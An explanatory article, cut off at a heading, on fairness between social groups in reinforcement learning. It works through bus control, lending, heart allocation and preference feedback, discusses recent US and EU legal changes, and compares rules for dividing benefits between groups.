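# Fairness between social groups in reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems

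## How one learned policy comes to affect several groups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to time traffic lights, recommend films, pick job applicants for interview and tune language models. In many of these uses, one policy serves a whole population, including groups that differ in income, race, age, disability or place of residence. Researchers who study fairness between social groups ask how much each group gains from the policy, whether the groups would choose the same policy, and what a designer should do if they would not.

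### A bus controller

Buses on a busy route tend to bunch. A late bus finds more people at each stop, spends longer letting them on and falls further behind, until the bus following it catches up. Transit agencies counter this by holding buses, which means a supervisor tells a driver to wait at a stop so that the gaps even out. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, describe an agent that recommends how long to hold. They tried it on two Chicago routes in 2022 and 2023, and to their knowledge this was the first time reinforcement learning had been used to control buses in live service.

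When a bus comes to a control stop, the agent receives six numbers, called the state: the gap to the bus ahead, the gap to the bus behind, the gap in front of the bus ahead, the position along the route, the estimated number of people on board and the estimated number getting on. The action is a holding time in steps of 30 seconds, including zero. The reward is a weighted total of the waiting and riding time that the hold saves or adds for the passengers it affects before the next control stop, with time saved counted as positive and time added as negative. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the agent in a simulator that followed individual passengers. They let the simulated drivers cut a hold short by up to half, because real drivers often ignore instructions.

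Average waits on the first route fell by 8.7% in the morning peak and 19.9% in the afternoon peak. On the second route they fell by 5.8%. Some of these reductions may have other causes, because the baseline was the two weeks before each trial, the afternoon service ran about 6% more trips during the trial, and the system also offered supervisors recommendations from a simpler spacing rule.

Fairness depends less on the averages than on how gains and delays are distributed among passengers. Holding a bus lets some people at the next stop catch it when they would otherwise have missed it, but it delays those already on board and makes others further along wait longer. The reward adds all these minutes together, and Rodriguez and colleagues measured waits, run times, crowding and transfer times for the service as a whole, not by social group.

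The designer chooses whose waiting time counts and how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Optimization of Bus Timetable* (2021) describes an agent that decides every minute whether a bus should depart. Its reward combines how full or empty the buses run with waiting time and the number of stranded passengers, so it reflects the bus company's interests as well as the riders'. In experiments, the agent needed 8% fewer buses and cut waiting times by 17% on average. The reward again combines all riders into one total.

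### Return and occupancy

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

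Whether a real problem satisfies the Markov property depends on what the designer includes in the state. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) built an agent that extends a metro network one station at a time, and used only its current location as the state. The travel demand that a new station satisfies also depends on the stations already placed, so the process is not strictly Markov. They accepted this to keep the problem small.

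The return of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected total discounted reward. The group return is the same quantity calculated for the members of one group, using that group's rewards. Michailidis and colleagues calculate a similar quantity for Amsterdam and Xi'an. They assign each cell of a city grid to a group by house prices and measure how much travel demand a new transport line satisfies for each group.

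A second quantity, the occupancy measure d(s, a), records how often a policy is expected to visit state s and take action a there, as a share of all (discounted) time. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give the link between the two:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

For a long-run average, the factor in front drops out. The formula separates the occupancy measure d, which describes what a policy makes happen, from the reward r, which describes how a group values it. Several groups can therefore have the same occupancy measure but different returns.

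Suppose that when a bus reaches the control stop, most riders from an outer district are on board and most riders from an inner district are waiting further along the route.

| Situation and action | Hold some bunched buses | Never hold | Always hold | Reward, outer district | Reward, inner district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gaps, let go | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even gaps, hold | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
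| Bunched, let go | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bunched, hold | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.5 |

Each of the three policy columns is an occupancy measure and sums to 1. A district's average return is the sum of its rewards weighted by this measure. The selective policy, which holds some bunched buses, gives the outer district 0.6 and the inner district 0.7. Never holding gives them 1 and 0, and always holding gives them −1 and 0.1. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. Under the selective policy, buses are bunched 0.3 of the time and held 0.2 of the time, so a bunched bus is held two times out of three.

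### Why groups fare differently

Groups can start from different positions, the environment can respond to them differently, and they can want different things. Chi and colleagues allow for all three differences by giving each group its own MDP. The MDPs share states and actions but may differ in starting distribution, transition function and reward function.

A difference in starting state alone can produce a gap between groups' returns that no policy can close. Chi and colleagues prove this with two states, only one of which gives a reward, and no way of moving between them. If the two groups start in different states, their returns differ by a fixed amount, which can be arbitrarily large.

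A difference in response means that the same action in the same situation leads to different results for different groups. Holding a bus for two minutes might restore even spacing in a district with bus lanes but achieve nothing in one with jammed streets. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) test for this causally by changing only the group, keeping the state and the decision fixed, and checking whether the next state or the reward changes. If it does, the environment adds inequality beyond what the groups inherited and what the agent's decisions cause. Treating the groups alike then does not, in general, make them equally well off.

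Groups want different things when they attach different rewards to the same events. For example, night cleaners and school pupils may depend on the same fleet, but an hour of service at 4 a.m. is very valuable to the cleaners and has no value to the pupils.

Chi and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between two groups' returns that includes these differences. Apart from scaling factors, the gap is at most the sum of the largest difference between the groups' rewards, the difference between the policies applied to them, and the distance between the distributions of states they visit. The groups' starting positions and responses both affect which states they visit. A designer can hope to bring those distributions closer together by changing the policy, but the difference in rewards is the same under every policy.

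### What counts as a conflict

Groups' preferences conflict only when their reward functions differ. Groups that share a reward function judge outcomes by the same standard, but one group does worse by it. If they differ only in starting state, they would choose the same policy, because an ordinary MDP always has a single policy that is best from every starting state. If the environment responds to them differently, a group-conditioned policy, which can act on a person's group memberships, can pick the best action for each group.

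When a resource is scarce, groups that seem to want the same thing can want different things from the policy. For example, two districts may both want the last bus of the night, but each district's reward counts only its own residents' time, so any given route earns the two districts different rewards.

A group prefers one policy to another if it gets a higher return under the first. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) ranks policies this way for people who share an environment but have different reward functions. A policy is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Groups are in conflict when they rank the undominated policies differently.

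In the bus example, always holding is dominated because holding only some bunched buses is better for both districts. The districts disagree about whether always holding is worse than never holding, but the city can rule out always holding without settling that, since both districts prefer the selective policy. Of the two remaining policies, the outer district prefers never holding and the inner district prefers selective holding, so there is a conflict. Without a conflict, all the undominated policies would be equally good for every group, because if every group preferred the same one of two policies, the other would be dominated. Some policy would then be best for every group, and the designer would only have to find it.

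Groups can conflict over a policy only if their reward functions differ, but different reward functions do not guarantee a conflict. For example, if one group's rewards are exactly double another's, both groups rank all policies the same way. Alamdari and colleagues rely on this fact to compare rankings without deciding whose gains are worth more.

Forbidding a policy to use group membership can also make groups' aims appear to conflict when they do not. Riders in two districts may want the same thing, but a holding time that suits one district's traffic may be wrong for the other's. The candidate policies considered when applying the definition should therefore include ones that use group membership.

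Much of the literature assumes that groups do not have conflicting goals. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assume that all groups share the same reward functions and differ in starting distribution and transitions. Chi and colleagues make nearly the same assumption when they move from theory to algorithms. Success at narrowing a gap under this assumption gives no evidence about groups that disagree over the policy's purpose.

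### Whose agent is it?

In the Chicago trial, one agent made recommendations that affected everybody, and the riders had no agents of their own. A language model trained on people's comparisons of its answers is likewise a single policy that affects many people.

In other work, each agent represents a person or a group and collects its own reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each affects the others' rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) treats fairness in this setting as a matter of how returns are distributed among the agents, separate from the total. It describes an earlier method that lowers an agent's reward when the agent earns either less or more than the others.

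Many agents can also jointly serve people who are not agents themselves, as a city's traffic lights serve its drivers. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) models this by replacing the single reward with a list that has one entry per user, where a user may be an individual or a group. The number of users need not match the number of agents. Fairness among agents is the special case in which the numbers match and each agent has exactly one user.

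Whether a problem has one agent or several is partly the modeller's choice. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) puts a whole fleet under one agent instead of giving each vehicle its own policy. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) also uses one shared policy, with total passenger time as the reward. If a city gave each bus its own agent, equal rewards across buses would have no value in themselves, because a bus has no interests. A fairness measure designed for agents that represent people would therefore measure the wrong thing.

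### From single decisions to sequences

Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns one-off decisions, such as whether to accept an application. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) defines two common tests. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and equality of opportunity requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of one.

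In a sequence of decisions, each one changes the circumstances of later ones, so a rule that looks equal at first can widen the differences between groups over time. Decisions also determine what data the system can learn from. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that a bank never discovers whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and that it may have the least data on people whom lenders have long excluded. The system can fill such gaps only by experimenting, so two similar applicants may receive different answers by chance. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach anti-discrimination law.

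The study of fairness in reinforcement learning began with *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016; usually cited in later work as 2017). The paper defines an algorithm as fair if, in any state, it never chooses one action with higher probability than another unless the first action's actual long-term reward is higher. In the paper's example, a firm may not target one pool of applicants over another if hiring from either would serve it equally well in the long run.

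The requirement never to favour a worse action applies throughout learning, and it provably makes learning very slow. Suppose there is a row of states in which one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start, and only the last state might give extra reward. Until the algorithm knows the last state's reward, it must choose between the two actions with equal probability. With thirty states, it would need about a billion steps to reach the end. Under a looser version, which forbids only favouring a substantially worse action, learning time no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with how far ahead the algorithm looks.

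Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, observe that this definition depends only on the reward of each action and ignores demographic information. In the hiring example, the reward is also the firm's, so the definition does not count what the applicants gain. Jabbari and colleagues conceded that an algorithm could satisfy the definition by favouring group A whenever A is the better choice and choosing at random whenever B is better.

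Research on fairness between groups followed soon afterwards. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) required the average cumulative reward, or return, to be equal for the majority and the minority. It called this demographic parity, although that term originally referred to rates of favourable decisions. Chi and colleagues allowed the returns to differ by a set margin and used the less confusing name return parity.

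In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) separated work on bias against social groups from work on sharing resources such as network capacity. They found that concern for social groups motivated most of the theory, but that practical applications lagged behind. In a later survey, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) found that definitions of fairness were highly inconsistent, that some were mutually exclusive, and that the choice between them was often arbitrary.

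Someone building or judging such a policy therefore does best to work out first which groups count and what each one gains, then how to divide the benefits and combine conflicting preferences, and then whether the result will last as the population changes. Training comes next, with one agent or many, and the trained policy must still be measured and tested with people.

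## Deciding which groups count and what each one gains

A designer can compare group returns only after deciding who belongs to each group and what counts as a gain for its members. Either decision can change whether the same policy is judged fair.

### Who names the groups

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that defines the groups, such as race, sex or disability. Sometimes the law specifies which attributes count. US lenders may not discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant gets some income from public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. Congress began this list in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and widened it in 1976. A federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets the detailed rules through Regulation B, most recently in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation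 B)* (2026).

In other work, designers and experts choose the groups. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to define two disadvantaged groups among patients waiting for a heart. One group is patients from communities that score at least 80 on an index of economic distress. The other is patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O or antibodies against more than half of potential donors.

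A cut-off like 80 puts nearly identical people in different groups. The index also describes the community, so a rich patient in a poor town counts as disadvantaged and a poor patient in a rich town does not.

### Missing and changing membership

Many datasets do not record the attribute that defines the groups, sometimes for legal reasons. Regulation B, for example, bars lenders from obtaining certain information about applicants, or from using it for anything except a test of their own practices. A designer may then guess membership from names or addresses, but random errors in these guesses make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have average returns of 10 and 6, and the guess is wrong for a random fifth of each. The people labelled as the first group then average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 and the others average 6.8, so a true gap of 4 looks like 2.4.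 In general, if the groups are of equal size and each has a random error rate e, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true gap.

In practice, errors in guessing which group people belong to are rarely random. A guess based on addresses, for example, will miss members of a minority who live outside its usual neighbourhoods, and those people may fare differently from the rest of the minority.

A designer can also ignore group labels and look at the people the policy serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one such measure, the average for the worst-served tenth of people. This can show that some people do very badly, but without labels nobody can tell whether they mostly belong to one race or one district.

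Membership also changes while a policy runs, because people age, move house or become disabled. Suppose a city counts residents with incomes below 20,000 as poor, and three of them earn 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000. A policy raises each income by 2,000. The third resident now earns 20,000 and leaves the group, and the remaining two average 14,000, the same as the three did before. The group appears to have gained nothing, although every member gained. Fixing membership at the start correctly shows a rise from 14,000 to 16,000. But over many years a fixed list leaves out everyone who becomes poor later, so a long-running service may need both averages.

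### Combinations of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can miss harm to people with a particular combination of attributes. For example, a population might be split by age and disability into four groups of equal size. If a transport policy gives a return of 8 to young non-disabled people and old disabled people, but 4 to young disabled people and old non-disabled people, the average return is 6 for young, old, disabled and non-disabled people alike. Comparing by age or by disability alone shows no gap, even though two of the four groups get half the return of the other two.

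One remedy is to check every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows fast. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024. If the designer also wants to check broader groups, such as all disabled women whatever their age, each attribute can be yes, no or ignored, and ten attributes give 3^10 = 59,049 groups.

Data run out long before that. A survey of 10,000 people has, on average, fewer than ten for each of the 1,024 combinations, and none for many of them. A designer who tests each combination at the usual 5% significance level should also expect to find about 51 apparent harms by chance, even if the policy harms nobody. Algorithms for many overlapping groups reduce the computation needed, but they cannot replace missing observations.

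Zilberstein and colleagues track the transplant rate for each of their two disadvantaged groups separately, but some patients belong to both. The rate for those patients could fall even as both group rates rose, if the extra hearts went to people with only one disadvantage. Adding a third rate for patients in both groups would take little extra work in a case like this. When a designer has little data, choosing a few such combinations in advance, based on known disadvantages, is probably better than searching through a thousand.

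### When a policy needs to know the group

A policy that ignores group membership can leave every group worse off. For example, suppose a job centre can offer a trade course or a language course. The trade course raises native speakers' earnings by 10 and recent migrants' by 2. The language course doesn't raise native speakers' earnings, but it raises recent migrants' by 8.

If the policy must treat everyone alike, it can equalise the groups' returns only by offering each course half the time, and then each group gains 5. A group-conditioned policy sends native speakers to the trade course and migrants to the language course, and they gain 10 and 8 respectively. The returns are less equal, but both groups are much better off, so the policy that ignores membership is Pareto-dominated.

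Often the designer can give the policy a measure of what causes the difference between groups, instead of group membership. The job centre could assign courses more accurately with a language test than by nationality, since some migrants speak the language fluently. Using group membership is most justified when nobody can measure the cause, or when membership changes how others treat a person, as when employers discriminate.

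### What the law allows

US credit law mostly rules out group-conditioned policies. Under the commentary to Regulation B, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may use no other protected characteristic. A lender therefore cannot use race or sex in a scoring policy, even to correct for a disadvantage.

Until this year, lenders also faced opposing legal pressure from disparate-impact liability, which Regulation B called the "effects test". It let applicants challenge a neutral-looking lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. The CFPB removed that test with effect from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders remain liable for neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics,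 but only where they intend to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. On this wording, a lender takes a legal risk if it picks a variable to help one racial group, just as it does if it picks one to do harm.

The CFPB also narrowed the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders extend credit to people who would otherwise be refused. Some programmes had used race or sex to decide who qualified. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. To use another protected characteristic, such as age or religion, it must show that each borrower would have gone without the credit because of that characteristic.

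Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August 2026, seven of them withdrew guidance that had encouraged such programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Two lawsuits challenge the new credit rule, which stays in force while they proceed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in the District of Columbia. The other began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, and the Center represents the plaintiffs, according to its announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The CFPB acknowledges that lenders still face liability under state laws and under the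 Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has read as allowing disparate-impact claims.

In employment law, however, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A presidential order of April 2025 made it federal policy to abandon such liability as far as possible, but an order cannot overturn the Court's reading of a statute. A hiring policy that does not use an applicant's race can therefore still break the law through its results, although a consumer lending policy with the same design would no longer violate federal credit law.

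The EU AI Act addresses a different question, whether a company may handle sensitive data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a covers what EU law calls special categories of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and income are not among them.

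Developers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, may process such data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendment extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which closely describes reinforcement learning.

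This permission covers auditing and repair. A group-conditioned policy that uses ethnicity in every decision would have to keep the data for as long as it ran, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, to 2027 and 2028, so the permission applies before the obligation does.

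### The bank's reward and the applicant's

Once the groups are fixed, the designer has to decide whose reward to add up. Suppose an applicant will repay a loan with probability 0.8. The bank gains 0.2 for each unit lent if the applicant repays and loses 1 if not, so it expects

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04.

Refusing a loan gives the bank a reward of 0, so a policy that maximises the bank's reward lends only when the chance of repayment exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. Otherwise it refuses, even though the applicant wanted the loan.

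The applicant has a different threshold. If they gain 1 from repaying a loan and lose 2 from defaulting, they expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from this loan, and they gain on average from any loan with a repayment probability above 2/3. The bank therefore turns away applicants with probabilities between 2/3 and 5/6 who would benefit from a loan. If applicants instead lose 10 from defaulting, they need a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91, and between 0.83 and 0.91 the bank profits from loans that hurt the borrower on average.

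A fairness check on the bank's reward detects none of this. A bank that refuses everyone earns zero from every group, so it satisfies return parity. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, observe that several extensions of group fairness to reinforcement learning measure the decision-maker's utility for each group. They also observe that this approach fails when a decision affects the lender and the applicant by different amounts.

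Their alternative measures the effect on the person. In an earlier workshop paper, Blandin and Kash, in *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, write W for the benefit that a person can expect from a decision rule, and τ for the smallest benefit that counts as a good outcome. Demographic parity then becomes

P(W ≥ τ | group 0) = P(W ≥ τ | group 1).

The groups must have equal chances of a good outcome, whatever decisions lead to it. Approving a loan that would ruin someone no longer counts as favourable treatment.

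Blandin and Kash also redefine equality of opportunity. The usual version compares people who are labeled qualified in the data, but a decision can affect who later looks qualified. A prison sentence, for example, may change whether a person reoffends. They therefore call a person qualified if some available decision rule would give that person a benefit of at least τ and keep the decision-maker's cost at or below ρ.

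Whether an applicant counts as qualified depends on which rules are available to the bank. In the loan example, suppose the bank must at least break even. If it can only approve or refuse at the current price, no available rule suits both the bank and the applicant, so the applicant does not count as qualified and the test does not count the refusal. If the bank could charge enough to gain 0.25 on repayment, and repayment stayed as likely, it would break even: 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. The applicant would then count as qualified, as long as the more expensive loan still left them better off by at least τ.

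### What the loan simulation found

Blandin and Kash tested these ideas in a simulated lending market with two groups. Each applicant has a credit score of 0, 1 or 2, which determines the chance of repayment. Scores can rise or fall after a repayment, a default or a refusal, and a disadvantaged applicant is less likely to move up after repaying. The lender has limited cash, so a default reduces what it can lend later.

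The reward is a weighted sum of the lender's profit, the applicant's next credit score, and a penalty for the difference between the two groups' scores. Blandin and Kash compared the best policies under three versions of this reward with a fourth policy, which maximises profit under a conventional constraint. The constraint requires the two groups' approval rates, among applicants more likely to repay than to default, to differ by less than five percentage points. The market is small enough that they could calculate the best policy for each case exactly. They averaged results over 5,000 runs of ten decisions each.

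| What the lender maximises | Profit | Average score, disadvantaged | Average score, advantaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 |
| Profit, with similar approval rates | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Profit and scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 |
| Profit, scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 |

The constraint on approval rates lowered both groups' scores and nearly doubled the gap between them. This was worse than levelling down, which at least closes the gap. Equal decisions did not produce equal results because the same decision affected the two groups' scores differently.

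Rewarding scores directly raised them for both groups and put the disadvantaged group ahead, which the gap column doesn't show. Adding the equality term narrowed the gap and raised both groups' scores further, but it left the lender with 30% of its original profit, a reduction few banks would accept without compensation. The term also widened the difference between the groups' shares of creditworthy applicants to 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 without it and 7.7 when the lender was rewarded for profit alone.

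All three parts had equal weight, and other weights would give other compromises. In their 2024 paper, Blandin and Kash prove that, with suitable settings, no group ends up with lower scores for the sake of equality. The simulation's transition probabilities are invented, so its numbers illustrate what can happen but don't estimate results for a real lender.

A credit score also differs from a benefit, since an applicant who needs a van to start work gains little from a better score if the bank still refuses the loan. Blandin and Kash replaced the lender's reward with a proxy for the applicant's welfare, but someone still had to choose the proxy.

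### Asking people what they want

Designers can also ask people which outcomes they prefer, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. In earlier surveys on organ allocation, people were mostly asked which of two patients should come first, or which patient characteristics should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, and used an algorithm to find a policy that produces the results people prefer.

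Each question showed two hypothetical systems, described by six outcomes. In one example, the second system would mean 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose either system or say the two were too close to call.

The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher values better. The weights are never negative, and Zilberstein and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1. If someone prefers system x to system y, the algorithm rules out every set of weights that gives y the larger sum. It asks up to 30 questions to narrow the possible weights in this way. If the result is still not precise enough, it switches to a slower procedure that provably converges.

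Zilberstein and colleagues circulated the survey in academic communities and received 26 complete responses, which took between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. The results exclude people who gave up early, after about eight questions on average. Each participant then answered ten more questions as a check. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, and 80.0% after excluding those that were too close to call. Three language models that also received participants' written explanations did no better.

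Zilberstein and colleagues combined the answers by averaging the participants' weights. Because utility is a weighted sum, a policy that does best on the average weights also maximises the participants' average utility. They then trained an allocation policy on US transplant records from January to March 2019 and simulated it on the rest of that year. They compared it with the current US policy and with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient who stands to gain the most years of life.

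| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | Greedy policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant rate within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
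| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy reached 95% of the utility of an ideal policy that knows the future, compared with 66% for the current policy. It beat the current policy on every measure except distance. The greedy policy scored 92%, even though it cut the transplant rate for hard-to-match patients from 58.5% to 56.2%. That outcome has a weight of only 0.10, so a loss to the group barely lowers the total.

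These weights reflect what 26 respondents want for disadvantaged patients. The patients themselves might want something else, so a designer who wants to know each group's return has to ask them.

### Whose feedback to collect

Asking people for their preferences is expensive, so developers of language models often use another AI model to predict those preferences and collect human answers to only some questions. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues study how to allocate a limited number of human answers when accuracy for each person matters.

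They start with a pool of questions, each of which asks one person to choose between two responses. Every question already has an AI-generated guess. A person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses about them, and a human answer reduces the error on its question to zero. The method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, repeatedly picks the question with the highest value of roughly

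expected error × the person's weight × (the person's utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Nobody knows the error in advance, so three other language models estimate it. The designer can double the weight of a chosen target group. The parameter ρ sets how much extra priority people get when the guesses serve them badly. At ρ = 1 they get none, and only the weighted average counts. At ρ = −5, a question to someone with utility 0.8 counts (1.4/1.3)^6 ≈ 1.56 times as much as an equally uncertain question to someone with utility 0.9. If the person with utility 0.9 belongs to the target group, their question would still go first, because the doubled weight exceeds 1.56.

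Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the unweighted average utility can leave one group with utility arbitrarily close to zero, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum. Giving the groups suitable weights avoids this.

Their main experiments used synthetic people with synthetic preferences and a budget that covered correct answers to 20% of the questions. Doubling the target group's weight at ρ = 1 sent over a third of the budget to that group, which made up about a tenth of the people. This raised the group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points but lowered both the overall average and the average for the worst-served tenth. Also changing ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points and almost eliminated the loss in the overall average. Favouring a named group and helping the worst-served are thus separate aims that compete for the same budget.

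Ding and colleagues then trained a language model on the resulting mix of human and AI answers. With the target group doubled and ρ at −5, training recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct answers would have given. Random selection and the rival methods recovered less. The priorities given to groups made little difference to the trained model, and mattered less than choosing informative questions. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of the model varied by at most 0.13 percentage points.

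The target group was also a random tenth of the synthetic population, so its members had no shared outlook. A real minority with distinctive views might gain or lose more. In a small further test, 13 human raters ranked the method ahead of random selection, but they judged how well responses suited the synthetic people rather than real ones.

### Disagreement inside a group

A group's average may not describe any of its members. In the heart study, the weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights cannot be negative, a spread that large means that a few people cared a great deal about this outcome and most cared very little. The largest of a set of non-negative numbers is at least the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, here 0.10 + 0.0256/0.10 ≈ 0.36, so at least one participant gave this outcome about a third or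 more of their total weight.

Such differences can change which policy people would accept. Suppose a group has two members and a policy has two outcomes. One member weights the outcomes 0.9 and 0.1, and the other weights them 0.1 and 0.9, so the mean weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A policy that delivers 1 of the first outcome and none of the second has an average utility of 0.5, but gives one member 0.9 and the other 0.1. A compromise that delivers 0.45 of each outcome gives both members 0.45. Averaging selects the first policy because its mean utility is higher. If both members had weighted each outcome 0.5, the mean weights would have been the same, but the first policy would have given each member 0.5 and both would have preferred it to the compromise.

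Rescaling each person's weights to add up to 1 also hides how much the decision matters to them. Someone whose life depends on it has the same total influence as someone with a mild opinion. A separate problem is that one person's 0.1 may not be comparable with another's.

A designer can report the spread next to each average, along with how the worst-served members fare. If the disagreement follows a recognisable line, such as age or type of illness, the group may really be two groups and should be split. Splitting leaves less data for each group, though. Dividing the heart study's 26 participants by a single yes-or-no attribute would leave about 13 in each group.

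## Choosing a rule for dividing the benefits

Once a designer knows what each group gains from each policy, somebody still has to choose between policies that favour different groups. Suppose a city can run one of four bus timetables. Half its riders are day commuters and half are night workers. The first two rows of the table give each group's return.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
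| Day commuters | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Night workers | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Product | 20 | 28 | 24.75 | 16 |
| Smaller return | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Gap | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The city would run T1 to maximize the total return, T2 to maximize the product of the returns, T3 to maximize the worse-off group's return, and T4 to give both groups equal returns. In the formulas below, J₁, …, Jₙ are the returns of n groups under a policy.

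### Adding up the returns

The total-reward rule selects the policy with the largest J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ, which here is T1, regardless of who gets the reward. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it ranks returns of 10 and 0 above returns of 4 and 4. It also fails the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one improves the outcome if the amount moved is less than the gap between them. Changing returns of (10, 2) to (9, 3) should therefore be an improvement, but the rule ranks them equally because their totals are the same.

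A designer can give each group's returns a fixed weight before adding them. If night workers' returns carry more than 60% of the weight, T2 overtakes T1, and above 75% T3 overtakes T2. But fixed weights can cause the agent to neglect a different group. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose engineers raise the reward for serving neglected areas and then find that the agent neglects other areas.

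### Limiting the gap

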